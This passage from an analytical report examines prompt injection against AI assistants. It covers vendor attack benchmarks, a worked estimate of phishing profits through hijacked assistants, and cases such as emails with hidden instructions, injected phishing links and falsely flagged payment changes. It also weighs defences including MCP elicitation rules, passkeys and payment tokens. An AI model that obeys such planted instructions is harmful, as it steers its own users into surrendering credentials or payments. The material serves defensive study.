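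The two coding results come from the same model and the same 40 scenarios. Only the attacker, Shade, changed. Gray Swan trained the second version for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic considers this stronger attacker unrealistically well equipped, but plans to use it as its main coding test from now on.

Nearly all the successful coding attacks on Fable 5.1 worked against an older model that was answering in its place. When Anthropic's filters suspect that a request involves hacking or biological weapons, an older model answers it, usually Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger Shade, Opus 4.8 handled about 64 percent of the requests and accounted for every successful attack. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks worked. That is an impressive result for Fable 5.1, but its users are still exposed when Opus 4.8 answers. thezvi reports in *Fable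 and Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2, the next version, still falls back to Opus 4.8 when necessary, so it may have the same problem.

OpenAI also uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red. Its indirect attacks succeeded 3.77 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, according to August figures in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79 percent of attacks, so about one in 500 succeeded.

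OpenAI also trains its models against this kind of attacker, which makes the test easier for Astra than an unfamiliar attacker would. Outsiders' attacks on Gray Swan's benchmark evidently gave Astra more trouble than OpenAI's own. If each attempt had an independent 0.21 percent chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3 percent of the time, but on Gray Swan's benchmark the figure was 8.5 percent.

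A model's rank on one test also does not predict its rank on another. In July, Claude Sonnet 5 was easier to hijack than Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, at 5.9 percent against 2.0 percent. In coding tests against the earlier Shade, Sonnet 5 did much better than Opus 5, partly because Opus 5 passed more than half its requests to the older model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released in late September, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. The company also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions.

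### No score for asking the user

The Gray Swan benchmark counts an attack as successful when the agent does something harmful and irreversible, such as sending private data to an outsider, deleting files, compromising a computer or making a payment. OpenAI lists the same kinds of harm. Neither company reports a score for attacks that make an assistant ask its user for a password or show a link to a phishing page. Anthropic doesn't say what each of its browser attacks was meant to do, so some might have involved a fake login, but it reports no separate result for those.

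Another OpenAI test also counts only what an agent does without permission. OpenAI placed Astra in simulated workplaces with mail, messaging and sales software, and counted unintended outcomes in seven categories, including unauthorised transactions and messages to outsiders. Under OpenAI's usual rules about when to ask the user for approval, 3.0 percent of Astra's runs had such an outcome, compared with 8.0 percent of Sol's. An agent that stops and asks the user to sign in is doing what those rules encourage, so the test would not count it as a failure.

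The published rates could be too low or too high for phishing. A model may recognise an injected request to email someone's files to a stranger as an attack more easily than a request to add one link to a summary, and training against the first may not help much with the second. But solicitation in conversation can take several turns, as it did with the data pirate, and a model that obeys once may stop pursuing the injected goal before the user has given anything away.

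The safeguards are also poorly suited to phishing through chat messages. Anthropic's auto mode has two layers, one for data coming into the model and one for actions going out, and the company argues that an attack has to defeat both. But a chat message asking for a password isn't the kind of action the second layer checks, so probably only the first layer protects against that sort of phishing. Auto mode's perfect score in the browser test therefore doesn't measure how well it stops such phishing.

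A test to measure the missing obedience rate would not be hard to design. The injected text would tell the assistant to get a made-up secret from a simulated user, and the grader would record whether the request or link reached the screen. Because the user is simulated, the test couldn't show how real people respond.

### Can vendors eliminate the problem?

David C of the National Cyber Security Centre doubts that vendors can solve prompt injection, because a language model has no separate channel for instructions. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Willison (2026) sees the role confusion experiments as further bad news, because they suggest that models can't reliably tell privileged text from untrusted text.

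On this view, training teaches a model to resist the attacks that its developers have thought of or their automated attackers have found, which leaves the rest open to new attackers. Apollo Raines, a developer quoted in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* (Arntz, 2026), makes the same point about filters that remove hidden text. Raines says every vendor should use them, but each new way of encoding the text creates another way around them.

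Attack success rates have fallen a long way in a year. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported in November 2025 that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7 percent of the time on the first attempt, 33.6 percent within ten and 63 percent within 100. It was then the best model in the comparison. In September 2026, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.7 percent of the time within ten attempts, although the set of attacks was different. The drop in computer use is just as large. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 78.6 percent of the time within 200 attempts, or 57.1 percent with safeguards on. Seven months later, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in two of 14 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each.

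In July, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In September, it reported none on Fable 5.1, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in 110 browser scenarios with auto mode on. An attack succeeded once against the older Fable 5.

The zero successes in the September test are less conclusive than they look. The test made 1,100 attempts on each model, and even if these were independent, a true success rate of nearly 0.3 percent could still have produced no successes. More importantly, the attackers had written their injections to beat Opus 4.7 and could not revise them against auto mode. The stronger Shade's results show how much practice can help an attacker.

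Anthropic also argues that real attackers are worse off than its test attackers, because they don't know the details of the system they are attacking and risk detection each time they try. This is reasonable for an agent that a company has built for its own use, but much less reassuring for a consumer assistant, because a criminal can open an account and practise on it in private. The researchers who hijacked Bing Chat, Gemini and ChatGPT mostly developed their attacks this way.

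The evidence supports David C on whether injection can be eliminated, since each improvement in the attacks has exposed weaknesses that previous tests missed. But the design of language models doesn't fix the success rate, which vendors have cut by a factor of ten or more on some tests. For a criminal who has to make money, that reduction may matter more than whether the rate ever reaches zero.

### A worked estimate

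Suppose a criminal plants the same text in many emails or popular web pages, telling the assistant to end its summary with a link to a phishing page. Every number in this example is invented.

| Step | Invented chance | People left |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads the text | | 1,000,000 |
| The model obeys | 0.5% | 5,000 |
| The link reaches the screen | 50% | 2,500 |
| The user enters a password | 4% | 100 |

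The criminal gets 1,000,000 × 0.005 × 0.5 × 0.04 = 100 passwords. If the campaign cost 500 dollars and each account sells for 10 dollars, the profit is 500 dollars, even though the model ignored the injection 99.5 percent of the time.

Attackers can accept such low rates because reaching one more reader takes almost no extra effort. Anthropic notes that someone can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim. Vendors need their assistants to resist nearly every attempt, because a criminal who fails with one reader loses nothing by trying the next.

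By the same arithmetic, if the vendor cuts obedience from 0.5 to 0.05 percent, the criminal gets ten passwords worth 100 dollars and loses money. Breaking even would then take five million readers, and a campaign that large is more likely to attract attention. Improving the link check or making people more suspicious would also help. Because the chances multiply, a tenfold improvement at any step cuts stolen passwords tenfold.

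An attacker who wants a particular administrator's account needs a much more reliable injection, because with the original figures the chance of getting any one person's password is one in 10,000. The attacker can also spend longer writing it, and the account may be worth thousands of times more than an ordinary user's.

The obedience rate is the hardest figure to take from a system card because a benchmark averages over many attacks, while a criminal can choose the best one. If one attack in a thousand always worked and the others never did, the average would be 0.1 percent, Fable 5.1's score on a single attempt. A criminal who found that attack would succeed with every reader until the vendor noticed. Real attacks are less consistent, but results from the earlier Shade also suggest that a low average doesn't rule out effective attacks. Without injection safeguards, only about 9 percent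 of its attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, yet it broke 31 of the 40 scenarios at least once.

The other figures are even less certain, because nobody has measured compliance with such a link and vendors don't publish how often their link checks miss a phishing page.

The example also suggests why criminals might be slow to adopt the method. Once an ordinary phishing email gets past the spam filter, the recipient reads the criminal's own words. A campaign that relied only on hijacking assistants would also need the model to obey, and it would lose almost all its potential victims at that step. However, adding hidden text to an email that is going out anyway takes almost no extra effort.

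### Malicious links in Grok's replies

The best-known case of criminals getting an assistant to show links to strangers involved no hijacking. In September 2025, researchers at Guardio reported that scammers were paying to promote video posts on the social network X. X didn't allow links in promoted posts, so the scammers put a web address in the small field under the video that names its source. Then they asked Grok, X's assistant, in a public reply where the video came from. Grok read the field and posted the address as a clickable link, which could lead to scams or malware.

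This was real criminal activity, but nobody had planted instructions that turned Grok against its own user. Grok was answering an ordinary question from its user, and the people at risk were bystanders reading the thread. The trick worked because the platform checked the post for links but didn't check Grok's reply.

The Grok case is relevant to the worked estimate because it shows that criminals can get a link past the display step on a major platform, and that they see value in having an assistant post it. Grok's name on the reply may have made the link look safer than it would have from an unknown account. It is unclear how many people clicked the link or how many lost something.

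### Emails written for a person and an assistant

In October 2026 the security company Barracuda described phishing emails that carry one message for the recipient and another for the recipient's assistant. In the first of two examples that Arntz summarises, the recipient saw a password-protected attachment and the password to open it. A hidden part of the email tried to influence how an assistant summarised or handled the email, which could mean describing it as legitimate or urgent.

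The second example was closer to payment fraud. A hidden block instructed the assistant to falsely list a change to a vendor's payment details as a priority action in its summary. An employee who made the change could send the company's next payment to a criminal. The attacker doesn't need a password or a phishing page, because the employee is already authorized to make the change.

Hidden instructions in an email give the sender a second chance to reach someone who ignored it. A person may rightly leave a suspicious message unopened and later ask their assistant what needs attention. If the injection works, the assistant lists the message as a task, without the odd sender or clumsy wording that made it look suspicious.

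Besides invisible text, Barracuda found instructions in encoded text and in the comments of an email's HTML code. Much of this may never reach a model, because some mail tools remove comments and hidden text before passing an email on. The sender usually can't know which tool the recipient uses. Arntz describes what the instructions could make an assistant do, but doesn't name any assistant that obeyed them or any company that lost money.

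### Planted text and confirmed victims

Scans of the public web in 2026 also found pages containing injected instructions for AI. A scan can count such pages, but it can't show whether an assistant read the instructions or whether a user saw the result. The motive can also be hard to judge. For example, the memory-planting links that Microsoft found in emails all promoted real businesses.

There is good evidence that people, including criminals, plant text for assistants to find. In the Grok case, criminals got a major assistant to display their links. But there is no publicly confirmed case of a hijacked assistant tricking a member of the public into giving up a password, one-time code or card number, either in the chat or on a phishing page.

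The simplest explanation is that such thefts are still rare, as Google said of real prompt injection attacks in 2025. Ordinary phishing works well enough that criminals have little reason to switch. But these thefts would also be easy to misclassify. The victim would remember typing a password into a login page, and the bank or employer would record the theft as ordinary phishing. The phishing server's log would show a visit from the victim's own browser. Only the conversation with the assistant would show that it had supplied the link, and an investigator would have to think to ask for it.

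## Logging in and paying without giving the assistant a secret

Theft through a hijacked assistant ends like ordinary phishing, with someone else using the victim's password or card. A defence that makes the stolen secret useless should therefore work against both, even if the model follows the injected instructions and the user believes the request. Other designs forbid software from requesting the secret in the chat, but this rule is easier to get around.

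### A form that may not ask for a password

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting assistants to outside tools, such as a calendar or a booking service. If a tool needs information from the user partway through a task, such as which of two accounts to use, it can use an MCP feature called elicitation. The tool sends a message and a list of fields, the assistant's software displays them as a form, and the user's answers go back to the tool.

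Model Context Protocol (2025), the June 2025 version that introduced elicitation, forbade tools from using it to request any sensitive information. But some legitimate tools need a secret, such as an API key for another service. In July, Barbettini and Dawson (2025) warned in *URL Mode Elicitation for secure out-of-band interactions* that without an approved method, developers would invent their own or ask for keys in the ordinary form. They proposed letting a tool send the user to a web page instead, and MCP added this option in November 2025.

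Under the current rules in Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), a tool must use a web page, not the form, to ask for passwords, API keys, access tokens or payment credentials. It may use the form to ask for a name, an email address or a username. The assistant's software has to show which tool is asking, let the user change the answers before sending them, and offer a clear way to decline.

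A malicious tool can break the rule. The form accepts only text, numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a list, and the tool writes the labels, so there is no special password field for software to block. Vercel's *Form mode vs URL mode in MCP elicitation*, a guide from a web hosting company, points out that a manipulated tool can request an API key through an ordinary-looking form, and that the model can't reliably refuse on the user's behalf.

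The rule also covers only requests from tools. The data pirate of 2023 asked for the user's name in Bing Chat's own replies, and a hijacked assistant could ask for a password the same way, without using elicitation. The rule still helps people who know about it, because they can treat any request for a password in an MCP form as a sign that something is wrong.

### The tool still chooses the address

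When a tool needs a secret, the web page option works as follows.

1. The tool sends a web address and a message explaining why the user should open it.
2. The assistant's software shows the full address and asks for consent, without loading anything from the page beforehand.
3. If the user agrees, the page opens in a browser window that neither the software nor the model can read.
4. The user enters the secret, which goes straight to whoever runs the page.
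5. The assistant repeats its original request, and the tool checks whether the user has finished.

As in a login handoff, the secret stays out of the model's context. But the tool supplies both the address and the explanation, and none of these steps confirms that the page belongs to the real service. A malicious tool could follow the procedure exactly and send the user to a look-alike domain.

The user's main protection is seeing the address. The rules recommend that software highlight the domain and warn about suspicious addresses, such as those containing Punycode. Punycode encodes non-Latin letters, some of which look identical to Latin ones. Vercel concedes that look-alike domains remain a phishing risk. It argues that the design is still worthwhile because the credential stays out of the assistant even when the user is phished, though this does little to help a user who has already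 sent the credential to a criminal.

Showing the full address is still better than using a Markdown link, which can hide the address behind a label. The rules also advise software not to make links clickable anywhere else in an elicitation request. Barbettini and Dawson wanted links confined to one place so that software could safely refuse to display them elsewhere. None of this applies to links in an assistant's ordinary replies, where the attacks on Copilot and ChatGPT put theirs.

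The Model Context Protocol rules also describe an attack that uses a genuine address. The attacker starts connecting a tool to an outside service, such as file storage, and receives a real link for approving the connection. The attacker sends the link to another user of the tool, who signs in and approves. If the tool treats the approval as the attacker's, it connects the victim's files to the attacker's account. Checking the address wouldn't help the victim, just as it wouldn't in the consent phishing that Datadog demonstrated, so the tool has to verify that the person who opens the link is the one who started the request.

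Not every assistant can use the web page option. Of the ten products and developer kits Vercel compared in August 2026, eight supported the form, but only three clearly supported web pages: the code editor VS Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cloudflare's kit for building agents. Anthropic documented both options for Claude Code, though a user had reported that web pages failed. Claude.ai and Google's Gemini CLI supported neither. Where only the form works, a developer whose tool needs an API key may be tempted to break the rule and use the form to ask for it. The Agent Client Protocol, another standard for agents, has also adopted MCP's address rules.

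### How a passkey proves who you are

A passkey replaces a password with two mathematically related keys. The user's device creates the pair, keeps the private key and gives the website the public one. CADE Project's *W3C publishes Web Authentication Level 3 as a web standard* explains that the device can then prove it has the private key without sending it. W3C, which sets standards for the web, gives the technical rules in *Web Authentication* (2026).

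Suppose a user has a passkey for a bank at bank.example. Signing in takes five steps.

1. The bank's server sends a challenge, which is a fresh random value.
2. The browser checks that the page asking for the passkey is on the bank's domain.
3. The device finds the passkey it saved for that domain and asks the user to approve, for example with a fingerprint.
4. The device uses the private key to sign data that includes the challenge and the page's real address, as recorded by the browser.
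5. The bank uses the public key to check the signature, and confirms that it covers the right challenge and address.

Suppose a hijacked assistant sends the user to a perfect copy of the bank's page at bank-login.example. The fake site can get a fresh challenge from the real bank and pass it to the user's browser. If the site then asks for the passkey for bank.example, the browser returns an error because the page is on a different domain. If it asks for a passkey for its own domain, the device doesn't have one. The user could be persuaded to create one, but it would work only on the fake site.

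An old signature wouldn't help the attacker either. Each signature answers one challenge, and the bank sends a new one at every login.

Passkeys don't rely on the user noticing that a site is fake. Under NIST's digital identity guidelines, a phishing-resistant login method must keep usable secrets from an impostor "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", meaning the person signing in. The guidelines add that it doesn't matter how the person reached the fake site. A passkey should therefore protect someone who followed an assistant's link just as well as someone who followed a link in an email.

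Some companies use several domains, and strict domain matching would force their customers to keep a separate passkey for each. The new version of the standard lets one passkey cover at least five related domains, according to PPC Land's *webauthn level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*. The browser must first check that the domains are related, so a criminal can't simply declare a phishing site to be related to a bank.

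### Passkeys, QR codes and remote agents

People can also use a passkey on their phone to sign in on a computer, by scanning a QR code on the computer's screen. NIST requires the phone and the computer to confirm by a short-range wireless signal, with a limit of 240 metres, that they are near each other. Permiso got ChatGPT to display QR codes, and an attacker could similarly have an assistant show a victim the code for a login started on the attacker's own computer. If the attacker were in another city, the login would fail because the victim's phone would be too far from that computer.

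The same requirement could make passkeys awkward for agents that use a browser on a remote computer, because the user's phone is not near that computer. The secure sign-in form in OpenAI's cloud browser, for example, takes a username, a password and a one-time code. If people keep passwords on their accounts so that agents can sign in, attackers can still use a fake page to ask for them.

NHIMG, a trade publication on digital identity, notes that a service with passkeys is only as resistant to phishing as the weakest other login method it allows, such as a code sent by text message. A criminal could use a fake page to tell the user that the passkey isn't working and ask for the password instead. The criminal can then log in with it if the real site still accepts passwords.

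Passkeys protect only the login, so they don't stop a hijacked agent from misusing a signed-in account, or a user from falling for consent phishing.

### Password managers and one-time codes

A password manager also checks the domain, because it stores each password with the site's address. It would normally not offer the bank password on bank-login.example, even if the page looked just like the bank's.

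The user can still copy a password from the manager and paste it into the fake page, which isn't possible with a passkey. The missing autofill is a good warning, but a user who has seen autofill fail on genuine sites may take it for another fault. A criminal who gets the password can use it until someone changes it.

A criminal who saves a one-time code can't use it later, but a fake site can relay it to the real site immediately, because nothing in the code identifies the page where the user typed it.

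1. The user enters a password on the fake page, and the attacker's software immediately enters it on the real site.
2. The real site asks for a one-time code, and the fake page asks the user for the same thing.
3. The user types the code, which may have just arrived in a genuine message from the bank.
4. The attacker's software submits the code before it expires, and the real site logs the attacker in.

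The attacker now has a session token and may not need another code until the session ends. Because of such relays, NIST doesn't count any method that relies on typing a code by hand as phishing-resistant. Codes are still worth having, since they stop criminals who have only a password from an old data breach.

### A card number that works once

An ordinary card number has the same weakness as a password, because the customer gives the same number to every shop. A payment token is a substitute for the card number that works only within set limits.

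OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* describes how this can work for purchases through ChatGPT. The user saves a card, and OpenAI sends its details to the shop's payment processor with a list of limits. The processor returns a token, which OpenAI passes to the shop to complete the order. The token works once, for one shop and one checkout session, up to a maximum amount in a stated currency, and it expires at a set time. Someone who stole the token for a $60 pair of shoes couldn't use it to buy a television from another shop. The payment company Adyen documents the same limits for its own tokens.

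OpenAI drew up this format in 2025. In March 2026 it removed Instant Checkout, its feature for buying things inside ChatGPT, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), published on 13 November, describes a wallet built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. At first, only Pro subscribers in the United States can use it, through OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet That Allows AI Agents To Pay For You* (2026), the user sees the items, the total and the chosen card before each purchase, and approves it with a check such as a fingerprint. The card network then creates a token with its own number, security code and expiry date. Neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card details, so an injection can't make the agent reveal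 them.

OpenAI expects that users will eventually approve purchases in advance, limited by a spending cap, a category of goods or a period of time. This would be more convenient, but users would lose the chance to spot a purchase they didn't ask for before it goes through. A hijacked agent might be able to spend up to the cap.

Card companies and some of their partners disagree about what should replace the user's card number. Some payment firms give agents a virtual card number, which is a separate number issued for online purchases. iProUP's *Mastercard presentó su plan para los pagos con agentes de IA* (2026) reported on 3 December that Mastercard's chief product officer, Jorn Lambert, said the company had just stopped using virtual numbers for agents. Lambert objects that they hide who is behind a purchase. With Mastercard's own tokens, the shop and the bank can see that an agent is paying,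 and a signed record shows what the customer asked for. That record should help to settle disputes, but a virtual number limited to one purchase would probably protect the user about as well against phishing.

Few people pay through agents so far. Mastercard's chief executive said the market's numbers were not yet significant, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*. In November, Visa was still testing such payments with merchants and processors in a programme with more than 140 participants, according to Business News This Week's *Visa Advances Global Agentic Commerce*.

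In Guardio's 2025 test, Comet gave a fake Walmart shop the card details saved in the browser. If Comet had paid with a token limited to one purchase, criminals running such a shop could have taken only the approved amount. They would also have needed a way to accept card payments, which makes them easier to trace. But the user's real card would still work, so a fake shop or a hijacked assistant could claim that the wallet had failed and ask for the number printed on the card, much as a fake login page could ask for a password instead of a passkey.

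### Four requests compared

The table shows how these designs apply to four requests that a hijacked assistant could make or lead to. The entries follow from how each design works, not from experiments with hijacked assistants.

| Design | Password typed into the chat | Fake login page | Form in a downloaded file | Name or address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP's elicitation rules | Forbidden to tools, but a hijacked assistant can still ask in its replies | User sees the address and has to judge it | Not covered | Allowed |
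| Password manager | Offers nothing, but the user can paste it | Offers nothing, but the user can paste it | Offers nothing, but the user can paste it | No protection |
| One-time code | Password alone is not enough, but the attacker can ask for a code too | Attacker can relay the code | Attacker can relay the code | No protection |
| Passkey, with no password on the account | Nothing to type | Browser refuses | Browser should refuse | No protection |
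| Payment token | Doesn't protect passwords; the user needn't type a card number | Doesn't protect logins; limits losses at a fake shop | The user can still type the real card number | Shop still needs them |

Attackers have the most trouble relaying a code typed into the chat, because it has to leave the conversation and reach their software before it expires. A form in a downloaded file can send the code faster. But the form in Radware's example sent its entries only once, when the user pressed the button, so an attacker would need a version that first collected the password and then asked for the code.

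A passkey's protection is also least obvious with the file, because there is no false domain to compare with the real one. W3C requires the browser to refuse a passkey request from a page that has no valid domain, or whose origin is "opaque", meaning the browser can't tie it to any website. A page opened from the user's own disk should fail this test, so Radware's imitation of Amazon couldn't use an Amazon passkey, though it could still ask for a password or a card number.

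### Names and addresses

None of these designs protects a name or a home address. The Model Context Protocol rules let a tool ask for such details in the form, as long as the user can review the request and decline. Banning these requests would make little sense, since a tool that books a flight needs the passenger's name.

Payment tokens don't replace these details either. The address record in the OpenAI payment format holds the customer's name, street, city and postal code as ordinary text, with an optional phone number. The shop needs an address to deliver the shoes, so a token would work only if the courier could turn it back into one.

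A bank can cancel a leaked card and a website can reset a leaked password, but nobody can change a person's date of birth. Computers accept a password as proof of identity, so engineers can replace it with better proof, but a name is valuable to an attacker simply as information. In Greshake's example, the government only needs to learn which journalist is reading a page.

The remaining defences have to work earlier, by stopping the model from obeying the injection, blocking the ways out of the conversation, or getting the user to refuse the request. Relying on the user to refuse may be the least reliable, because people in the experiment by Zhan and colleagues readily told a persistent chatbot about themselves.
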